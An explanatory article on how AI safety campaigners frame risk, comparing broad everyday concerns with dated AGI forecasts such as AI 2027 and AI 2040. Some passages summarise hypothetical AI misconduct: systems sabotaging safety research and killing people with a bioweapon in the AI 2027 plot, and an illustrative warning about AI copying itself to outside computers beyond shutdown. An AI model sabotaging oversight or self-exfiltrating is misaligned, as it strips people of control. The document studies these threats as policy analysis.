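# Broad concern or dated forecasts in AI safety messaging

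## The choice between broad messages and dated forecasts

AI safety messaging is the effort to persuade voters, journalists and legislators that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave harm and that governments should act before it does. Campaign groups, researchers and forecasters do most of this work. Most of them agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about how to describe it, particularly about whether to say when it will come.

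The campaigns' requests range from ordinary regulation to a ban. Design It For Us, in *Tell Congress*, invites Americans to write to congressional leaders in support of safety standards, auditors inside the leading AI companies, and a regulator that can block dangerous models. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, from the video creators at Team Human, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has promised to deliver its supporters' signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

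ControlAI and Pause AI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Groups with such different politics are unlikely to agree on when a given kind of AI will arrive, so coalitions like this have a practical reason to leave dates out.

### AGI, timelines and the meaning of a named year

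Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of these tasks. A timeline is a person's estimate of when such a milestone will arrive.

Forecasters define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions, from systems that can do "most economically valuable work" to systems that transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely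 used and when it affects society. So one expert who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may disagree about the day it arrived. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares its arrival to entering a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from below and plan for it, but once inside they cannot say at which step they entered. Ord thinks AI is already at the edge of the cloud, and points to a piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems count as AGI.

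Strictly speaking, a timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years, and the single year in a headline summarizes that spread. Suppose a forecaster holds the following view, which uses made-up numbers.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 18% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
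| 2032–2035 | 16% | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2045, or never | 15% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year for AGI, the mode, is 2028. The median is 2031, meaning the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving by then. Either year is an honest answer to "when?", but a listener who takes "2028" as a prediction will probably see it fail, because the forecaster gives a 74% chance that 2028 will end without AGI.

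Real timelines have this lopsided shape. Ord describes the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suspects that a policymaker who understood the whole curve would summarize it as "no idea when it will happen", and he thinks this is a better summary than "4 years". The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that comparable AI would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". The first remark describes the peak of a distribution and the second describes its far edge, and a journalist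 could fairly report either.

### Two choices inside "vague or concrete"

Anyone writing a warning about AI has to decide how specific to be about the harm and whether to attach a date. These are separate decisions, but arguments about messaging often treat them as a single scale from vague to concrete. The following four versions of one warning were written for illustration.

| | No date | With a date |
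|---|---|---|
| General harm | AI is advancing too fast, and people could lose control of it. | People could lose control of AI by 2030. |
| Specific harm | An AI company will let its own systems run its research, and those systems will copy themselves onto outside computers where nobody can switch them off. | By 2030, an AI company will let its own systems run its research, and those systems will copy themselves onto outside computers where nobody can switch them off. |

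Describing the harm in more detail makes it easier for listeners to picture and for experts to dispute. It also gives legislators something to regulate. A legislator could draft a rule on AI systems that run AI research without holding any view about 2030. Adding a date shows how urgent the matter is and lets anyone check later whether the speaker was right. "People could lose control of AI by 2030" is urgent and can be checked, but it doesn't describe the harm in enough detail for a lawmaker to know what to prohibit.

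Actual messages can be general or specific, and dated or undated, in all four combinations. Team Human's pledge, that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it", is general and undated. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, which gives a date but no particular harm. AI 2027 combined a detailed story with a year in its title.

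Messages about everyday concerns tend to be specific and undated. On its page, Team Human asks how many scams and deepfakes people must put up with, how many artists have to compete with copies of themselves, and how many children will grow up under algorithms that no parent chose. These things are already happening, so they need no forecast. Such a message is broad in that many people already share the feeling behind it, but it can still be exact about the harm.

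Some dates are deadlines for lawmakers rather than forecasts. Design It For Us wants Congress to act "before 2027", a date that could pass without discrediting anyone's view of the technology. Speakers can also convey urgency without naming a year. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a round-up addressed mainly to fellow advocates and possible funders, Gates (2026) says only that the window for slowing AI down is "likely short".

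### Three positions

Some writers give dated forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define a milestone exactly (the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering), publish the year by which they expect it, and tell readers whenever they change their minds. Ord's advice to communicate the whole range is a more cautious version of this approach, since it still gives years but doesn't single one out.

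Other campaigners argue for rules by appealing to concerns people already have, such as jobs, children, scams or the pace of change. Their audience does not need to accept any forecast.

Others warn of extreme danger without giving a date. On its home page, ControlAI cites experts who put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with nuclear war, but it gives no year. People who warn this way may say openly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, or they may not mention timing.

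The positions fit messages better than organisations, because a single campaign can combine an undated warning with existing concerns. On its page, Team Human first warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity, then discusses scams and deepfakes.

### Support, salience and what "mobilise" means

Whether a message works depends on what its sender wants it to do. Political scientists distinguish support, the side people take on an issue when asked, from salience, how much the issue matters to them when they vote or act. A voter may tell a pollster she favours strict rules for AI companies, then choose her senator based on the cost of health insurance. If most voters were like her, polls would show strong support for AI safety, but senators would face very little pressure to act on it.

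Salience is harder to measure than support. According to Good Authority, a site that explains political science to general readers, no method is universally accepted, but the usual one is to ask people to name the most important problem facing their country. Answers shift with the news, so an economic crisis can lead fewer people to name immigration even if nothing about immigration has changed. The question also conflates how important an issue is with how badly it is going, so someone who cares most about the economy may not name it in a good year. Leeper and Robison raise a more serious doubt in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, where they argue that the importance people say they attach to an issue plays an insignificant role in how they vote. If that holds for AI, a rise in the share of people who name it as a top national problem is weaker evidence of political force than it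 looks.

"Mobilise" is just as vague. At the least, it can mean that people become more worried. It can also mean that they back a policy when a pollster asks, write to or phone a representative, or change their vote. Most campaigns ultimately want a law, which also needs legislators who are willing to pass it. A message may succeed at an early step and fail at a later one, for instance by frightening people who then do nothing. Survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, mostly measure worry and stated support.

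Campaigners pressure politicians in different ways. Team Human collects postal codes so that it can send each signature to the signer's representative. Guardrails Action addressed candidates directly. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that the group warned of "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who did not commit to safety regulation. Such a threat works only if politicians believe that AI matters to enough voters.

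### How the choice arose

For most of AI's history, experts asked to predict human-level AI would have given a date too distant to campaign on. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts a 1972 poll at a London lecture series in which most respondents expected human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a much larger survey from 2016, which asked a more careful question. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate gave an even chance of this within 45 years.

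| Who answered | When | What had to arrive | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | About 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | 2020 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2070 |
| Users of Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
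| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, by a strict test | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 and those for Metaculus come from Sarma and colleagues. The researchers' median year hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was launched between those two surveys. The Metaculus users' median moved much further, though not always earlier. 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that it moved two years later in the year to February 2026. All five groups of forecasters in that review had shortened their estimates in recent years, and company leaders gave the nearest dates, two to five years away.

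The expert panel's median forecast of 2050 looks like an outlier partly because of how AGI is defined. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039. Without that assumption, the even-odds year would be later than 2050.

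An analysis of old predictions cited by Sarma and colleagues gives a reason to distrust such numbers. It found, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The researchers' 2047 and the panel's 2050 were each 24 years away when the forecasts were made. Recent progress also counts against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

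Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described in an April 2025 essay how the debate over AI timelines had changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and argued that preparation would take so long that it should begin at once. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years and wanted to work on present problems such as bias and surveillance. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. By the time of Toner's essay, as Ord summarizes it, many people with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is what "short" used to mean. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was true only in technology circles, and said that a room of computational physicists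 had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them. The objection matters for messaging because most voters and legislators are also outside those circles.

Shorter estimates turned an academic question into a practical one. In 2016, a campaigner who quoted the median researcher's estimate would have been asking politicians to worry about 2061. By 2026, the Metaculus median was within two presidential terms. Publicity grew over the same period. Two widely signed open letters in 2023, one calling for a pause and the other warning of extinction, drew public attention to the danger. AI 2027 followed in April 2025, and in 2026 AI became an election issue. In his victory speech, covered by Nextgov, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology leaders for digging bunkers while they warn that their own creation "risks human extinction".

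## The case for giving dates

Most of the public case for dated forecasts comes from one small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story, with dates, of how superhuman AI might arrive. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could. They also asked people who disagreed to say so publicly, so that anyone could check years later who had been right.

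Kokotajlo (2021) had made a similar complaint four years earlier in *What 2026 looks like*, which praised the researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI catastrophe but noted that they "don't give dates, or durations, or any numbers at all really". Dates and durations are easy to confuse. The claim "AI will go from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year" gives a duration, and it could be true whether coding is automated in 2027 or in 2045. Several of the arguments for dated forecasts require only durations.

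### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Co-author Eli Lifland summarized the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2025 and 2026, AI systems get better at writing software and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating coding completely, and China steals OpenBrain's model. The systems then take over building their successors. When staff find signs that the latest one is sabotaging safety research, a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control of the AI.

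*AI 2027* starts from measurable trends, such as computing power. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 67 times as many. The scenario gives OpenBrain's first new model 4 × 10²⁷, which is 200 times GPT-4's total.

They then wrote one period at a time, asking what would follow from the events so far. When they reached an ending, they threw the whole draft away and started again. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said that when they got to "the really crazy parts in 2027" they would stop and run war games. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts at the story's April 2027, which the group regards as the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

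The games gave the authors new ideas. In one, the players asked their AI systems to build a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which made a treaty easier to agree on. The president also used the device to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote the second ending mainly because they wanted to see what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. They also tried to write a good outcome that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

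None of the authors expects events to match the story. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. Even if each of a story's ten independent claims is 90% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step causes a different problem. In Lifland's example, there is a 3% chance of some wild event each month. Most likely, nothing wild happens in any given month, so a story built this way would contain no wild events. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Wars and financial crashes, which could cause delays, are also unlikely in any one month, so a step-by-step story tends to leave them out and reach its outcome too early. That is a good reason to treat the story's year as the most likely year, with the median some time later.

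AI 2027 describes itself as neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. Its authors wanted readers to notice questions they had missed and to argue back, and they offered $100 for each error found and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. The response disappointed them. Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people had entered, mostly with poor work.

### Making the danger easier to picture

Lifland's main argument for the format as a way to reach the public is that a danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read a scenario to the end. Both points are plausible, but they apply to scenarios with or without dates. A reader can picture a company losing control of its research systems without knowing the year. A year links the scenario to the reader's own life, since a parent can work out how old her daughter will be in 2027. Researchers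 have tested in survey experiments whether that makes people more worried.

The year matters more if the aim is to persuade people that AGI could come soon. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) hoped that the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get sceptics to say exactly where they disagreed, which an undated story could not do.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges a drawback in a footnote to its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. People tend to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A vivid story about 2027 can therefore make readers more confident in that date than its writers are. That is an error for a forecaster whose stated goal is accuracy, though a campaigner may welcome it.

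### Telling officials whether the decision is theirs

A politician who hears that AGI is coming "eventually" can reasonably leave it to a successor. A date removes or confirms that excuse, depending on whether AGI is expected before the politician leaves office. This argument needs calendar years because the forecast has to be compared with a term of office.

A single year, whether the median or the most likely one, is still a poor guide for officials, who need to know how likely AGI is before they leave office. The imaginary forecaster in the table of made-up timelines has a median of 2031 for AGI. That year might reassure a president whose term ends in January 2029, although the same forecaster gives a 26% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. For a senator elected in November 2026, who will serve until January 2033, the chance is above one half.

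Officials also need to know when to start preparing. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, writes that the equipment for checking whether another country is secretly training powerful AI would take one to two years to get ready. If two governments wanted to sign a verified agreement at the end of 2028, work on the equipment would have to begin between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. The earliest plausible date for AGI matters more than the best guess for this decision, because the only downside of having the equipment early is the expense, whereas it is useless if it arrives late. The AI Futures Project focuses on this early possibility when it summarizes its position in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, writing that AGI "might be built soon" and that people should prepare for that.

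A date does not tell officials what to do, however. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He based this on trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Less than a year later, *AI 2027* used nearly the same date and depicted that race as a cause of catastrophe. A senator who believed both forecasts would want to act quickly, but wouldn't know whether to speed up American AI development or slow it down.

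### Testing policies against a story

The group also uses scenarios to find faults in policies. *Scenario Scrutiny* suggests trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The group considers it "a big red flag" if nobody can write one. A proposal that passes this minimum test may still be bad. The table adapts the group's examples.

| Proposal | Question that comes up in writing the story |
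|---|---|
| Develop AGI through a democratic, multinational project | Who would run it, and how? |
| Retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI | How long before AI can do the new jobs as well? |
| Beat China to AGI | What would the United States do with a lead of one year? |
| Sign an international safety agreement | What would stop a country that gains by cheating? |
| Pause before AI can replace human programmers | Will the means of checking compliance exist by then? |
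| Make AI companies liable for harm | What would a company do if it doubted its own AI and its rival was two months behind? |

The question about a pause came from the group's own work. While drafting its next scenario, the group had the United States and China agree to stop before either built a superhuman coder, then realized that much of the technology for verifying such a deal didn't exist. It added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop that technology. The group's real-world policy priorities changed as well.

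This is the best argument for detail, and it hardly depends on the year. To answer the questions in the table, a writer has to decide who acts, in what order, and how much time passes between events. Moving the story from 2027 to 2035 would not change most of the answers, though it would give everyone more time to prepare.

The British government tests policies without relying on a predicted arrival date for AGI. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six critical uncertainties into five contrasting futures. All five assume no action by the UK government, so that officials can try out policies in each. The 2030 in the title is the year the scenarios look ahead to, not a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

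Using several futures also guards against becoming too attached to one scenario, which the AI Futures Project calls perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. A story has to pick one path, so its writer can't easily say, as the group puts it, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers may spend their time disputing a detail that the author thought unlikely, or design a policy that works only if that detail comes true.

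### AI 2040, a date to aim for

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, also has a year in its title but calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

In the deal that Alexander's introduction describes, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of these. The countries move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies continue to develop AI under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe.

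The length of the delay is based on the risks of waiting. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. The group calculates that a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could use them to build dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a small, easily hidden set of machines would be enough. These risks suggest a delay of one or two decades, but not 2040 in particular. Alexander says that the story reaches superintelligence as early as 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if it took until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should wait until 2100.

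*AI 2040* gives something like its plan only a 5–20% chance of happening, so AI could develop in many ways without proving it wrong about 2040. The scenario's real forecast, which is less prominent, is that superintelligence might arrive around 2030 without a deal. If superintelligence were much further off, there would be far less reason for such a drastic agreement. People who know only the titles of the two scenarios could also easily conclude, wrongly, that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

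The plan is meant to give people something to compare other proposals with. Alexander remembers Kokotajlo describing it as a floor, so that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, voters can ask whether the result would be as good as the plan's. Alexander also cites Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it is good to recommend what would actually help even if the audience is "probably not going to listen".

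Some readers responded as the group had hoped. One commenter on the announcement objected that the scenario omits the obvious possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. The objection is precise and useful, and a call for "international cooperation on AI" would not have provoked it.

### Earning trust by being checkable

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 looks like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. *AI 2027* credits the piece with predicting chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning), models that run longer before answering, American restrictions on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. According to Alexander, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published the 2021 piece.

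The forecast also had errors, and Alexander lists three. The export restrictions came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted. AI matched people at the strategy game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The predicted surge in AI propaganda didn't happen. Kokotajlo also wrongly expected the internet of 2026 to be split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, but he was right that AI assistants would do serious economic work that year.

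The misdated items hurt him surprisingly little. Readers gave him credit because the things he described had happened, even if years earlier than he predicted. They might have been less forgiving if he had put one of those dates in the title.

Nobody can check a forecast that has no date. Smaller dated predictions also let people check a forecast before its headline year arrives. The early chapters of AI 2027 made claims about AI agents in 2025 and 2026, and Alexander now says the scenario correctly predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

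Kokotajlo's accurate forecast is limited evidence that he can date the moment when AI starts to improve itself rapidly. People noticed the forecast because it turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar attempts that failed. Kokotajlo himself told Sun that dozens of people could have written something as accurate but were busy with other work. The forecast also stopped before AGI, so it shows only that he could extrapolate several years of fairly steady progress.

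In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that anyone who held his errors against him should produce an equally detailed and more accurate forecast of their own from that year. The comparison is fair when rival forecasts exist, but it also shields a forecaster from criticism when others wisely declined to guess.

### Saying what one believes

Suppose a campaigner expects AGI in 2028 and asks a legislator for safety audits that begin in 2031. If she doesn't mention her forecast, he will think the timetable is sensible, though she believes it is three years too late. The omission misleads him about the decision he has to make. This argument from candour holds whether or not dates are persuasive.

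Critics suspected that AI 2027 gave a near date to frighten people. When a reader put this to Kokotajlo online in 2025, he replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. The group's published history of his estimates supports him. His median for AGI fell to 2027 in December 2022, more than a year before the first draft of AI 2027, and stayed there until early 2025.

By publication, though, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because changing it would have been "annoying". He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster. The group explained this in the notes, but many more people saw the 2027 in the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name had drawn more attention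 to the year than the group had expected. In November 2025 they added a paragraph to the front page saying they didn't know when AGI would come, and they have revised their estimates several times since.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo put being correct first among his aims, writing clearly and engagingly for a wide audience second, and reaching powerful groups "maybe third". One reader replied that someone who really expected disaster within a couple of years would be founding a lobby group and asking followers to call Congress. Kokotajlo objected that he had never claimed to be that confident, and said that others were better at advocacy. His answer is consistent with treating a forecast as information. Campaigners who use his date have a different aim, and they need a reason other than his sincerity to think it will help them.

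Candour requires people to state their uncertainty as well as their best guess. "Even odds by 2028, but it could easily be ten years later" meets that standard better than "2027" does. People who have no estimate, or whose range runs from 2028 to 2060, are equally candid when they say they don't know.

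## The case for starting from concerns people already have

Some campaigners leave forecasts out and appeal to worries people already have, such as jobs, children using chatbots or a data centre planned nearby. They think politicians will act on the gravest dangers only when much of the public is pressing them to do something about AI.

### A field that kept the public out

In 2026 the news site Transformer published a long version of this argument, *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is insiders' slang for ordinary people). It argues that AI safety excluded the public "by design". For years the movement's advocates relied on closed meetings, money and long technical blog posts. They feared that publicity might start a race to build superintelligence, and they had some reason to, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped inspire the founding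 of OpenAI. But their silence left lobbyists and populist politicians to explain AI to the public.

Turnout at two events suggests that the AI safety field was missing people who already had concerns about data centres. In March 2026, about 200 people came to the largest AI safety protest in American history, in San Francisco. Six months earlier, hundreds had gone to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people, to oppose one data centre. More than 100 of them spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Both accounts come from Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* (2026).

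The essay advises safety advocates to give up some control of their story to people who are already angry. In practice this means protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, with local people making the case to their neighbours. Alex McCoy, who then ran the left-wing arm of the campaign group Humans First, called these issues "symptoms" and saw the underlying problem as a small set of billionaires who answer to nobody. People who resent a data centre they weren't consulted about and people who fear an uncontrollable AI can both object that a few companies are deciding for everyone.

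John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". His own career shows a danger of angry language. The Center for AI Safety hired him, then parted ways with him about two weeks later when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words.

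The essay's evidence is interviews and the failure of the quiet approach. Its writer acknowledges that no hard numbers show a broader movement would make AI laws easier to pass.

### From everyday worry to rules on catastrophe

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains how anger about ordinary harms could lead to rules on extraordinary harms. The table gives more detail on the paper's main example, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

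| Step | How it would work in this example |
|---|---|
| Everyday worries raise salience | News of a death makes parents care about AI when they vote or write to a representative. |
| Salience creates "policy demand" | Legislators hear from several groups at once and have more to gain by acting than by siding with the industry. |
| Legislators pass rules with general uses | A law requires testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. |
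| The rules extend to the gravest risks | Auditors who already inspect AI companies start checking for dangerous capabilities. |

The process needs a push from outside because voters care little about AI itself. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but they connected AI with several of those problems. A campaign about AI and unemployment can therefore build on an existing concern, which is easier than creating a new one. Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with people who already protest and sign petitions, such as white-collar workers who use AI heavily and fear for their jobs.

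Their evidence for the first step is that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the international summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. This is one episode, and someone who searches for "AI regulation" after such a story may only want an age limit.

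Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a precedent for the later steps. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate causes, and campaigners eventually joined them into a single agenda called "the environment". They offer this as a way of thinking about AI, not as a prediction. The comparison is encouraging partly because many environmental problems share a cause. Burning less petrol, for example, reduces both smog and global warming. It is much less clear that a law to protect office jobs would also make a company less likely to lose control of its AI.

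### Three barriers to talking about extinction

Why not tell people about extinction directly? Trippenbach and colleagues name three psychological barriers.

People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and worldview, often by playing down or rejecting the message. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may therefore attract people's attention without holding it.

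People also underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 1,024 after five years. Someone who saw only the first doubling and expected the quantity to keep growing by 1 every six months would guess 11. *AI 2027* depends on this kind of growth, so readers who picture steady progress will find its last chapters absurd.

Finally, people engage most with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child. The 1983 television film *The Day After* changed public opinion even though it depicted a nuclear war that had not happened. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

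These barriers affect some messages more than others. Poor intuition for exponential growth is mainly a problem for forecasts of rapid change. Reluctance to think about death affects any warning of extinction, whether or not it gives a date. A vivid story or a named year can partly make up for a warning's lack of connection to daily life.

All three barriers are borrowed from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Extinction came last in its message test, but the ranking doesn't show why. In a pilot study by Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, most of the 100 participants said they were more worried after reading a short text about catastrophic risk, so the barriers are probably not absolute.

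### No date to miss

A campaign that calls for audits because chatbots are harming children doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2035, so it loses no credibility when forecasters revise their estimates. If AGI arrives in two years, auditors will already be at work, and if it takes thirty, the law will have protected children in the meantime.

Two arguments for a mass movement show the advantage most clearly. Wilson wants one because AGI may be only three to five years away, and he advises discounting plans that need longer. If those years pass without AGI, he loses much of his case for urgency. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls for a mass movement, one that includes unions and churches. Its author thinks superintelligence may well be decades off, and emphasizes a complaint that doesn't depend on timing, which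 is that a tiny elite is gaining too much wealth and power.

Broad messages can still be wrong about the present. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township brought up water, but Understanding AI points out that data centres use little of it compared with farms or factories. A campaigner who repeats a false figure about this year's water use can't blame the uncertainty of the future, the way a forecaster who misses a date fairly can.

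An undated worry also gives a legislator no particular reason to act this year, unless the harm is in the news.

### Whether the support buys the right laws

In September 2025, Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* made the main case against mass campaigning. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects politicians to respond to public demand for "AI regulation" with laws that satisfy the public but do little for safety. Useful safety policy also keeps changing with the technology. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand by the time Leicht wrote, and its members might have treated any change to that demand as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no similar count for the risk of extinction.

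Jobs are his clearest example. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* (2026), he predicted that 10% unemployment would halt AI deployment but not development. Companies would hold their systems in-house and keep building better ones. Workers would get what they asked for, but the systems that most worry safety researchers would be further from public view.

This is a serious problem for the last step in the table. Testing before release does not cover a system that a company never releases. Audits and whistleblower protection could, but only if the law applies to AI that companies use internally. Campaigners who begin with chatbots would have to insist that the law cover internal use, which grieving parents have no obvious reason to care about.

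Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact and is also worried about advanced AI, raised a similar objection to data-centre bans in 2026. He cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere. The most advanced training happens at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local ban that has stopped one. He also argues that a politician who backs a ban can claim to have dealt with AI, so a bill to regulate the models themselves would seem like an unnecessary second AI bill. Masley says he is unsure about all this, and that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

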